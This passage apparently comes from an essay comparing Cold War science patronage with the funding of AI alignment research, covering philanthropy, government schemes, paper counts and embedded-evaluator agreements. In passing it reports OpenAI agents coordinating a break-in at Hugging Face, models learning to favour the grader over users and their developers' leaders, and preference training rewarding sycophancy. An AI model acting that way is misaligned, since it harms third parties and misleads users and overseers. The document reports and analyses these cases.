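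Tania Babina and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, came closer to observing the same scientists under a different patron. They studied researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow fields had suffered large, temporary cuts in federal funding. Private money replaced part of the lost funding. After the cuts, the researchers published less, especially basic research, and produced more patents, which were more likely to belong to private companies.

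These results are evidence against the view that a good scientist does much the same research whoever pays. But the cuts changed the amount of money as well as its source. A researcher short of money may give up basic work first, even if no company has asked for anything else.

Interrupted funding can also change a field by driving people out. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* discusses a study that used American tax and census records to follow the staff of medical laboratories. Reviewers had approved the renewal of a major federal grant for every laboratory, but some had to wait for the money, and the delay pushed some people out of the field. Unsteady budgets had a similar effect on research into test monitoring in the 1990s.

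### Selecting honest researchers

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that a patron can shift a whole field without changing anyone's mind. In their model, honest researchers study the same question by different methods, some of which happen to give results that suit a company. The company funds the researchers who use those methods and asks for nothing in return.

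With more money, these researchers carry out more studies. Universities reward productive people, so these researchers also win more of the jobs and train more of the students, who learn their methods. Researchers who use other methods publish less, and some leave. The published evidence shifts in the company's favour, even though every study is honest and everyone appointed had a strong record.

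Holman and Bruner's historical example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Some researchers tested whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, while others thought the test should be whether patients lived longer. Drug companies had good reason to fund the researchers who measured suppression, since the drugs did suppress the beats. When researchers finally counted deaths in a large trial in the late 1980s, patients taking either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those taking a placebo.

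The arithmetic of selection is simple. As an illustration, suppose that two groups of researchers are the same size, and that funding lets one of them double each round while the other stays as it is. After n rounds the funded group's share of the field is

share = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1)

Suppose also that 80% of the funded group's studies favour the company's product, compared with 20% of the other group's, and that nobody in either group ever changes methods.

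| Round | Funded group's share of the field | Studies that favour the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 89% | 73% |

Few real fields double that quickly, but a small advantage also compounds. If two groups start at the same size and the funded one grows 10% faster each round, it has 72% of the field after ten rounds (1.1¹⁰ is about 2.6, and 2.6 / 3.6 is 0.72).

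The usual remedies work badly here. Disclosure would reveal little, because the researchers can truthfully declare that the company never interfered. Holman and Bruner point out that independent funding may even make matters worse. If a public agency enters after the third round and awards grants according to publication records, it will give about 89% of its money to the group the company had already enlarged. To undo the selection, the agency would have to deliberately favour the neglected methods and accept applicants with fewer publications.

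The model shows what could happen, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the patron can tell in advance which researchers will be useful. A drug company can do this by reading their earlier papers. The Navy could do it roughly, by favouring physical oceanographers over biologists, but it could not have known that Henry Stommel's interest in the thermocline would lead to a theory of deep currents. A second patron would also slow the process if it supported the researchers the first one passed over, as the National Science Foundation did for some deep-sea biology in the 1960s.

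Historians could look for selection by following careers. If a patron mainly persuades people, individual scientists should change topics after they get the money. Richard Backus, the fish specialist who joined the underwater-sound group at Woods Hole, is an example. If a patron mainly selects, most scientists should keep their topics while hiring and training change the field around them. Seismologists who had always been interested in the deep Earth, and found that Vela Uniform would pay them to study it, fit this pattern. Selection would also make it easier to reconcile Barth's view that seismologists never lost control of their discipline with the evidence that military money changed it. Each seismologist could have kept control of his own research while the Pentagon decided how many colleagues he had, and in which subjects.

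## Who pays for alignment research and what gets studied, 2015 to 2026

Philanthropists, governments and frontier labs (companies that build the most capable AI models) pay for alignment research. Philanthropic grants are the easiest to trace, because the main donor publishes its totals. Lab spending is the hardest to trace and may well be the largest.

### Philanthropy

The biggest philanthropic funder of alignment research is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set it up and still provide most of its money. It began funding work on AI risk in 2015, when few others did. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, helping to build a company that now also funds alignment research.

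Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It was on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. These totals include computer security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), so they overstate its spending on alignment research. Longterm Wiki, a site that checks its facts automatically, cites a count that puts the organisation's 2024 grants for technical safety research at only $28 million, a sixth of that year's total, though the count may have missed some grants. About 68% of the $28 million, or $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do and how they behave.

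Coefficient Giving now makes bigger grants with fewer people involved in each. A typical grant needs the approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, nearly equals the total it committed in 2024. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving is open about steering the field. It encourages some grantees to come back with larger plans, and it helps create organisations it thinks should exist.

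Other donors give much less. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 to $40 million. Even at the top of that range, the two together would give about a seventh as much as Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that in 2025 it directed more than $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. These donors make its funding less dependent on one couple, but the same staff still choose the grants.

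### Governments and joint schemes

The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research around the world. It started in July 2025 with £15 million, plus computing power from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million (21%) from OpenAI, and Microsoft had also joined, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government gave no separate amounts for Microsoft, Amazon or Anthropic, so the industry's total share could be much higher. Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropic funds also contribute.

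Paying for a fifth of a fund doesn't necessarily give a company that much control over which research is chosen. The project received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The advisory board includes a Google DeepMind researcher and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, but also academics with no obvious stake in either company.

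The winning projects look quite unlike the work labs usually publish. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems and the rules that govern them. Two Stanford researchers are studying a training method that follows a known probability distribution, which could make the results easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so OpenAI is helping to fund a design that differs sharply from the autonomous agents it sells.

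Governments also fund research on their own. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a £59 million programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute. These budgets cover testing and policy advice as well as alignment research, so they are hard to compare with grants.

### What the frontier labs provide

Frontier labs support alignment research by hiring researchers, giving them computing power, letting some outsiders study their models, and making grants. Some of the grants are public, but there is no reliable public total for the salaries and computing.

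Even a lab that wanted to publish its total spending on safety research would have trouble deciding what to count. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has both public benefit and "for-profit value". Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and easier to sell, so an accountant could reasonably record the cost as either safety research or product development.

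Promises of computing power are also hard to check from outside. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on aligning superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had left. Without published accounts, outsiders could not tell how much of the promised computing power the researchers had received.

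A university researcher with a large grant can rent computers but cannot easily get records of how millions of people use an AI product and what goes wrong, because only the company that runs it has them. AI companies share some of these records, but often keep a say over what outside researchers publish.

### Fortunes that rise with the labs

Some of the philanthropic money now comes from the labs' success. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). That removes a private motive to protect the company, although the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

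Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 may lead to much larger sums. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) distinguishes what the company has already set aside from what its people have promised.

| Source | Approximate value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | The company has contributed the shares but has announced no timetable for giving |
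| Employees' pledges | $23 billion at $95 a share | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching of those pledges | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on what employees pledge |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | "Voluntary, revocable", with no recipients chosen |

The fund holds 846.8 million shares. Between the close of the first day's trading and the following Monday, the share price fell by $9.53, which reduced the fund's value by about $8 billion. That is roughly eight times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in the whole year.

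None of this money is specifically for alignment research. Anthropic has suggested that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, for instance if many workers lose their jobs to AI. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share of what employees give.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, granted only $7.6 million in 2024. It has since promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, as part of a $25 billion commitment, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The programme covers four areas and includes a part on AI model safety, which OpenAI says will support independent testing, industry standards and "foundational research". When it announced its plans, the foundation did not say how much it would spend on that part.

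Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes from such arrangements that if future donations depend on the share prices of AI companies, the budget for independent scrutiny will rise and fall with the companies under scrutiny. The worry is reasonable, but it is more about how much money there will be than what donors will choose to study. A former Anthropic employee could still donate shares to a critic of Anthropic. A harder problem would arise if a scandal or a crash in AI shares made scrutiny more urgent and cut its funding at the same time.

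### Counting 9,439 papers

Budgets show little about which questions researchers study, so it helps to count their publications. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington).

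They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "testing" and "alignment", which removed about half the papers. An OpenAI language model then judged whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability. That left 1,178. The model put each of these into one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after release, ethics and bias, safety of agents, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security. (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.)

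Because many papers have authors from several institutions, the researchers divided the credit:

credit = the institution's authors / all the paper's authors

A paper with two OpenAI authors out of four therefore counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Safety and reliability made up about an eighth of the university papers and a sixth of the company papers, so the companies were not neglecting safety research overall.

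Companies increasingly studied alignment and testing, mostly in models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Company papers on generative AI were also more influential, averaging 78 citations against 22 for university papers. These figures understate OpenAI's influence because the data omit its best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. The data record only 17,709 citations for OpenAI in total.

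The study's most striking result is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with what it classifies as high-stakes problems in use. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers. The table shows the numbers of papers after dividing the credit, and the shares calculated from the totals above.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
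|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Effects on behaviour, including persuasion | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
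| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole difference between 4% and 6%. Without them, both shares are about 3%. Several of the universities have medical schools, which gives them a reason to study hospitals regardless of who pays. Companies, however, gave accuracy twice the share that universities did. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts or writes faulty code, so this fits the finding from studies of other industries that companies favour research on things they can sell.

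Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching for keywords, which makes the counts rough. A paper had to mention hospitals, clinicians or health insurance to count as medical, so one on diagnosing patients might have been missed. Many of the papers they did count had little to do with risk. The language model classed only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research. So the 4% and 6% measure how often papers mentioned certain subjects, and the share that studied the dangers is probably smaller.

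The comparison between companies and universities also has a weakness, because the patrons whose influence it is meant to measure also influence universities. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to start a centre for AI safety at Berkeley, and researchers often move between universities and labs. If the same donors and ideas affect both groups, the comparison will understate the influence of patrons.

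The count includes only published work. Companies may study harms that arise when their systems are in use without publishing the results, and the study found that publishing fell somewhat between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. A company that studies a danger in private may still fix it, but nobody else can check or use the work.

The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation funded the study. Its authors work on the AI Disclosures Project, which wants companies to release more data, and this is also the study's main recommendation. These interests do not undermine the paper counts, which other researchers could repeat, but they may have affected which eight subjects the authors called high-stakes.

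### From philosophy to experiments

The subjects of AI safety research have changed a great deal since 2005. A catalogue of the field's history, posted online in 2026, lists 323 hand-collected events, such as new organisations, publications and grants. Foundations and strategy (the philosophy of long-term risk and the mathematical theory of agents) fell from 67% of the events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety research rose to about 60%.

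Those percentages make the decline sound steeper than it was. The catalogue has only nine events for the first period, so 67% is six events. The last period has about 82 events that aren't grants, and 6% of those is about five. So the number of recorded events in foundations and strategy hardly changed, while the number of other events grew. The compiler also searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones, and a small new organisation counts as one event, the same as a major law.

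Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how a safety topic can become ordinary engineering. People compare a model's answers, and developers use their preferences to train the model to give answers that people like better. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a step towards safer AI, and the method later proved very effective at making chatbots useful. A keyword search in the same catalogue finds 25 papers on this and related methods from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Most of the recent papers are probably about making better products. Counting them all as alignment research would therefore probably exaggerate the field's growth, but excluding them all would omit one of its main achievements.

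The catalogue also compares papers with grants:

ratio = papers on the topic / (the topic's grants × average papers per dollar)

The ratio for interpretability is about 37, meaning the field has 37 times as many papers as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The grant figures exclude salaries at the labs, which is a simpler explanation than the compiler's, a mismatch between money and attention. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both employ interpretability researchers, who can write papers without grants. The figures also exclude investment in interpretability start-ups. The ratio is therefore better evidence of who pays for interpretability than of whether it is short of money.

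Grants missing from the catalogue also weaken the compiler's claim that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The catalogue lists about $335 million of grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025.

### Competing lists of neglected questions

Critics of the field disagree about what it has neglected, partly because they fear different things. Strauss and colleagues are most concerned about harm to people who use AI now. They mention lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had become romantically attached to them. No paper in their sample dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four dealt with moderation and filtering, the systems companies use to block harmful material. Strauss and colleagues blame these gaps on commercial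 incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms.

Companies have an obvious motive to avoid studying such harms, since a published study could help someone sue them. But universities, which had no product to protect, also devoted only 0.4% of their papers to effects on behaviour. Academics may have been uninterested, or they may have lacked the data. If they lacked the data, the companies' control of their own records could have produced the gap in both places, even if no company discouraged anyone from studying these effects.

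Other critics regret the decline of the theory of agents, which asks how an ideal decision-maker would reason and what goals it would pursue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long led this work, turned to communications and policy in 2024. The theory's defenders argue that experiments on today's models may not carry over to much more capable ones. The AI Security Institute also warns that methods that work on current models "may not hold up tomorrow". It now funds mathematicians and learning theorists through the Alignment Project, and Coefficient Giving is paying for Tsimerman's institute. These funders, both outside the labs, have evidently decided that the field needs more mathematics, though neither is quite returning to the old theory of agents.

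*Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August 2026, criticizes funders for waiting for applications instead of recruiting senior academics. Its main example is verification, which lets one party check another's claims about its AI systems. Verification researchers have borrowed from two cryptographers' work on opponents who cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. The essay reports finding no sign that any AI safety funder had offered the two money to continue that work. The Alignment Project had funded other cryptographers, mostly to work on watermarks, hidden backdoors and proofs that certain problems are hard to solve. Only one of its grants was explicitly for verification.

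Myers's results for medical grants would predict that pattern, since calls for applications mostly attract people already working on similar topics. They also suggest that the essay's remedy, paying whole research groups to change direction, would be expensive. Some funders could probably afford it, given how fast budgets are growing. Coefficient Giving quickly approached Tsimerman, which suggests that at least one funder has started to recruit in the way the essay recommends.

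The dangers of many AI agents acting together are a better example of a neglected topic that later caused harm. Strauss and colleagues found research on the safety of agents "notably absent" from the companies' work up to March 2025. In 2026 OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face that lasted several days. More published research might not have prevented it, and the companies may have been doing some privately. Still, they were developing agents to sell, so they had the means and a strong reason to study how groups of agents behave.

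The change in topics may reflect the arrival of capable language models as well as patrons' preferences. In 2005 nobody had a language model to experiment on, so philosophy and mathematics were almost the only ways to study the problem. Once capable models existed, researchers could test them, look inside them and train them differently, and many would have done so whoever funded them. This probably explains most of the relative decline in work on the theory of agents. That subject was not short of donor funding, since it received more grant money per paper than the field's average in the 2026 catalogue.

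The influence of patrons on alignment research is harder to separate from that of technology after about 2020, because the labs had decided which technology to build. They chose large language models and then chat assistants and agents, and alignment researchers adopted methods that suited those systems. Technology also cannot explain the shortage of research on harms that arise when people use AI systems. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by March 2025, when the count by Strauss and colleagues ends, so researchers who could get the data had plenty to study.

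## Does the Cold War comparison hold for AI labs?

The armed forces mostly paid for research on the natural world, not on their own products, so unwelcome results rarely harmed them. The Navy, for example, wanted to know if the thermocline hid submarines. An AI lab makes, owns and sells the models that its alignment researchers study, so a researcher who finds a serious fault in a model may delay its launch or give someone evidence for a lawsuit.

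The closest Cold War cases are therefore those in which the patron had caused the thing under study. The Atomic Energy Commission's bombs produced fallout, and the Navy's sonar added noise to the sea. Both patrons paid for much related science, but the neglected questions included some whose answers were likely to restrict the patrons' own operations, such as those about iodine-131 in milk near the Nevada test site and the effect of sonar on whales. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest looking for gaps in alignment research wherever an answer could force a lab to change or withdraw a product.

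### Owners, rivals and deadlines

Lynn Sykes could estimate the yields of Soviet nuclear tests from records that anyone could obtain. Outsiders can also query released AI models and study downloadable ones. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen done without the companies' help. But outsiders need a lab's permission to observe a model in training or see what it does inside the company before release.

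AI research also moves much faster. The sea floor hardly changed while the Navy kept its charts secret, so the data were still worth having in 1995. A METR review published in November 2026 covered the models Anthropic had in July, and even that delay matters when a company may have stronger models by the time anyone reads it. Neglected questions can get attention sooner, too. Published company research on the safety of agents was scarce up to March 2025. By February 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were taking part in a trial assessment of risks from agents working inside their own companies.

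AI labs keep secrets from one another, whereas the Pentagon kept them mainly from the Soviet Union. But rivalry can also lead labs to give outsiders more access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to admit independent evaluators in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. The Navy had no competitor whose openness might have pressured it to release its depth charts.

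Alignment research has several sources of support, but they cannot replace one another. A foundation can pay a researcher's salary and computing costs, but it cannot give her access to an unreleased frontier model. A researcher who loses a lab's goodwill may therefore lose access to the models she studies, even if she keeps her funding.

### Training from human feedback

Seismology prospered after 1959 because both supporters and opponents of a test ban could use it. Training from human feedback has had similarly broad support, because safety researchers hoped it would make models more obedient and companies used it to make them more likeable.

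People choose between two answers, A and B, and a separate model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a franker one, the flattering answer's score will be higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, and training will push the chatbot towards flattery. The formula does not measure whether the answer is true or good for the reader.

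The same training serves both safety and sales when users want accurate answers and can recognise them, but the two goals diverge when users like an answer that is wrong. Strauss and colleagues list sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among the dangerous side effects that alignment research has overlooked. Similarly, in seismology, regional waves mattered most for a complete test ban but got less attention than distant waves, which interested both the Pentagon and academic seismologists.

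The parallel has limits. A company has some commercial reason to reduce flattery, because a programmer soon tires of an assistant that approves faulty code. OpenAI has also worked with outsiders on a related problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their joint research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high scores. As this training continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for, and even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

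Sales cannot explain why researchers developed the method, since OpenAI was a nonprofit with no chatbot to sell when it published the influential version in 2017, but sales probably explain much of the method's later growth. The Pentagon similarly expanded the use of seismic arrays, which relied on a technique that oil prospectors already had but earthquake seismologists could not afford.

### How far each channel of influence applies

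Watkins and Ohnesorge's six channels all have some counterpart in AI, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Few published papers study harms to people who use AI products, which suggests that companies affect which questions researchers study. This is modest evidence, since universities neglected the same subjects almost as much. Strauss and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the companies' choices, that their research teams have become closely integrated with their product teams.

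Labs may also influence how researchers think about AI risk. According to Strauss and colleagues, the companies' occasional disclosures concentrate on malicious use and ignore profitable uses that could do as much damage. In outside testing, however, limited access to models restricted the work of Apollo Research and METR more than their thinking. Until recently, evaluators often received a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the failure behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research and METR were already making this kind of argument before the labs offered them deeper access.

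AI labs supply many of the instruments that alignment researchers use. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts access to models and credits for running them. Oceanographers similarly depended on the Navy for the submersible *Alvin*, though dependence alone does not show that it changed anyone's findings.

The evidence on policy is mixed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, which could cost his company money. He said the key step in verifying any agreement to do so was giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) replies that METR is too close to the company and too small, and that proposing it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Neither position shows how lab money affects researchers' views. Measuring that would require comparing researchers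 with similar expertise and different employers.

There is even less evidence on how researchers describe their motives. People employed by a company can hardly present their work as free of commercial interest, but they may believe that the company's interests and the public's are the same, and some probably joined for that reason. Historians of AI do not yet have internal records like the old Navy files that Oreskes could compare with oceanographers' memories.

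Control over data is by far the best documented of the six. Strauss and colleagues list what only the companies have: users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to shape a model's behaviour, and internal test results. The agreements that labs signed with outside evaluators in late 2026 give more access than university researchers usually get, but also specify what the evaluators may not publish.

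### What outside evaluators may see and publish

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices, on its equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to see the unpublished material on the public's behalf. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

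A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The terms differ, and the protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", so OpenAI can ask to delay publication. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with two of OpenAI's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
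| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may remove | Material in categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
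| Further limits | Anthropic decides what the categories cover | OpenAI must confirm what its employees say, or the assessors must establish it independently | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly states the conditions. OpenAI must approve the staff members who take part, and decides whether they get any further access they request. It pays for computing but not for the assessment. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

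Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

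METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, which was broader than the rule it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. In the assessment of four companies that spring, by contrast, METR had reported that, with a few stated exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Secrecy may therefore be tightest on the safety questions that competitors most want answered.

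*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR was able to reveal about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. In a private version, the company gave a best estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

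Heezen and Tharp's map of the Atlantic left out the secret contours, but the profiles published with it let any reader check the main discovery. Readers of METR's report, by contrast, know its conclusion and which kinds of evidence are missing, but cannot repeat the central calculation. They therefore have to trust METR in a way that Sykes's critics never had to trust him.

### Wilson's arms-control experts

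*Strange Stability*, by the Harvard historian of science Benjamin Wilson, is about experts who campaigned for nuclear arms control while weapons makers paid them in private. According to Matias's (2026) essay on the book, it describes a "doctrine of development without deployment", under which scientists could oppose putting a weapon into service and still support research on it. That research paid for much of Cold War science, and the experts gained money and influence.

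One of Wilson's examples is Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory of decoupling to Soviet scientists in 1959. In 1968 he and Richard Garwin, another physicist, argued in *Scientific American* against an American missile-defence system. According to Wilson, their first draft had supported the system, and the magazine's editors steered them to the opposite conclusion. Later activists took the two men as models of the independent nuclear scientist, without realising that both had contracts with weapons makers.

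Matias sees parallels in technologists who say that society can protect itself only by developing more dangerous systems. He also warns that insiders can define "safety" and "alignment" to suit themselves, as Wilson's experts did with "stability". Anthropic looks like a fair target for this criticism. AP (2026), citing METR's analysis, reported that by November 2026, two months after Amodei's appeal for a slower pace, the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The usual defence is that a company that slows down alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. That may be true, but a company could use the same defence at almost any level of danger, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is motivated by caution or self-interest.

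The comparison also faces good objections. Bethe and Garwin's contracts were hidden, whereas everyone knows who employs a lab's researchers. The contracts also did not stop the two men from opposing the weapon, so Wilson's argument works only if the money was in development and opposing deployment cost them little. In 1959 Bethe accepted the theory of decoupling even though it damaged the test ban he wanted, so a scientist with strong interests can still follow the evidence.

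Another reply is that outsiders can check experts on AI more easily than experts on nuclear weapons. Matias draws on a naval officer's review of the book, which argues that nuclear weapons are used so rarely that governments have to rely on experts' forecasts. People use AI systems every day, and the attack on Hugging Face actually happened, so outsiders can test some warnings about AI, though not those about systems that do not exist yet. Matias also admits that independent researchers like him have a financial interest, since they are asking for stable jobs evaluating AI.

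### The case for and against lab patronage

Labs offer researchers the most capable models, enough computing power to study them, and a direct way to apply their results. Goodfire's researchers, for example, will examine what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, and OpenAI's staff will use their findings to make safety improvements. An academic might publish the same discovery and wait years for a lab to act on it. Alignment researchers usually want their patron to use their work, whereas Stommel's rebels at Woods Hole wanted freedom from the Navy's missions.

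Labs have also allowed the publication of findings that embarrass them, such as Apollo Research's finding about OpenAI's leaders. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's previous risk report that spring, it expected Anthropic to revise the public text in line with its review. Mowshowitz points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit assessors.

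Published research that embarrasses an AI company is weaker evidence of its researchers' freedom than it seems, because the public sees only the results that companies allowed to be published. A lab can abandon a project after a worrying early result, or share the result only with its own engineers. These decisions leave as little public trace as the whale research that the Navy never commissioned.

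Labs also choose whom to hire and which outsiders to admit. OpenAI's checks on Transluce's staff cover security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable concerns. But in Holman and Bruner's model, a patron can shift a field by choosing among honest people whose methods differ. Personal ties may have a similar effect. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks a financial auditor in that position would probably have to withdraw. Mowshowitz, who welcomes OpenAI's scheme overall, says Goodfire's part in it looks a lot like contract work.

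The most serious charge against AI labs is that they will not support research that could justify stopping AI development. Vela Uniform gives some reason to doubt this, because the Pentagon paid for the seismology that removed one of the main technical objections to a nuclear test ban, even though many of its officials opposed a ban. But other powerful officials wanted a treaty, and the intelligence services needed the same science with or without one.

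A lab has its own reason to pay for research on dangerous behaviour, because an unreliable model is a bad product. It has much less reason to pay for research on how to verify that every company has stopped training a certain kind of model. It would do so only if someone with power over the lab wanted to be able to stop, such as a regulator or a chief executive who was serious about slowing down.

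### Safeguards and their Cold War counterparts

Having several patrons helped Charles David Keeling get round his director's preference for occasional surveys of carbon dioxide. Having several funders can similarly protect alignment researchers' salaries and grants. METR, for instance, says it depends on donations rather than fees from the companies it assesses. Multiple funders do less to protect researchers' access to models, because each lab controls its own. An evaluator that works with several labs is in a stronger position, since it can compare how candid they are and would still have work if one of them ended the arrangement.

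Open data let seismologists contradict the American government in the 1980s. Strauss and colleagues similarly want independent researchers to have structured access to records of how deployed AI systems behave. But users' conversations with chatbots often contain private information, which earthquake records don't. AI companies also fear that disclosures could expose them to lawsuits, so Strauss and colleagues think researchers will probably need some legal protection for this access.

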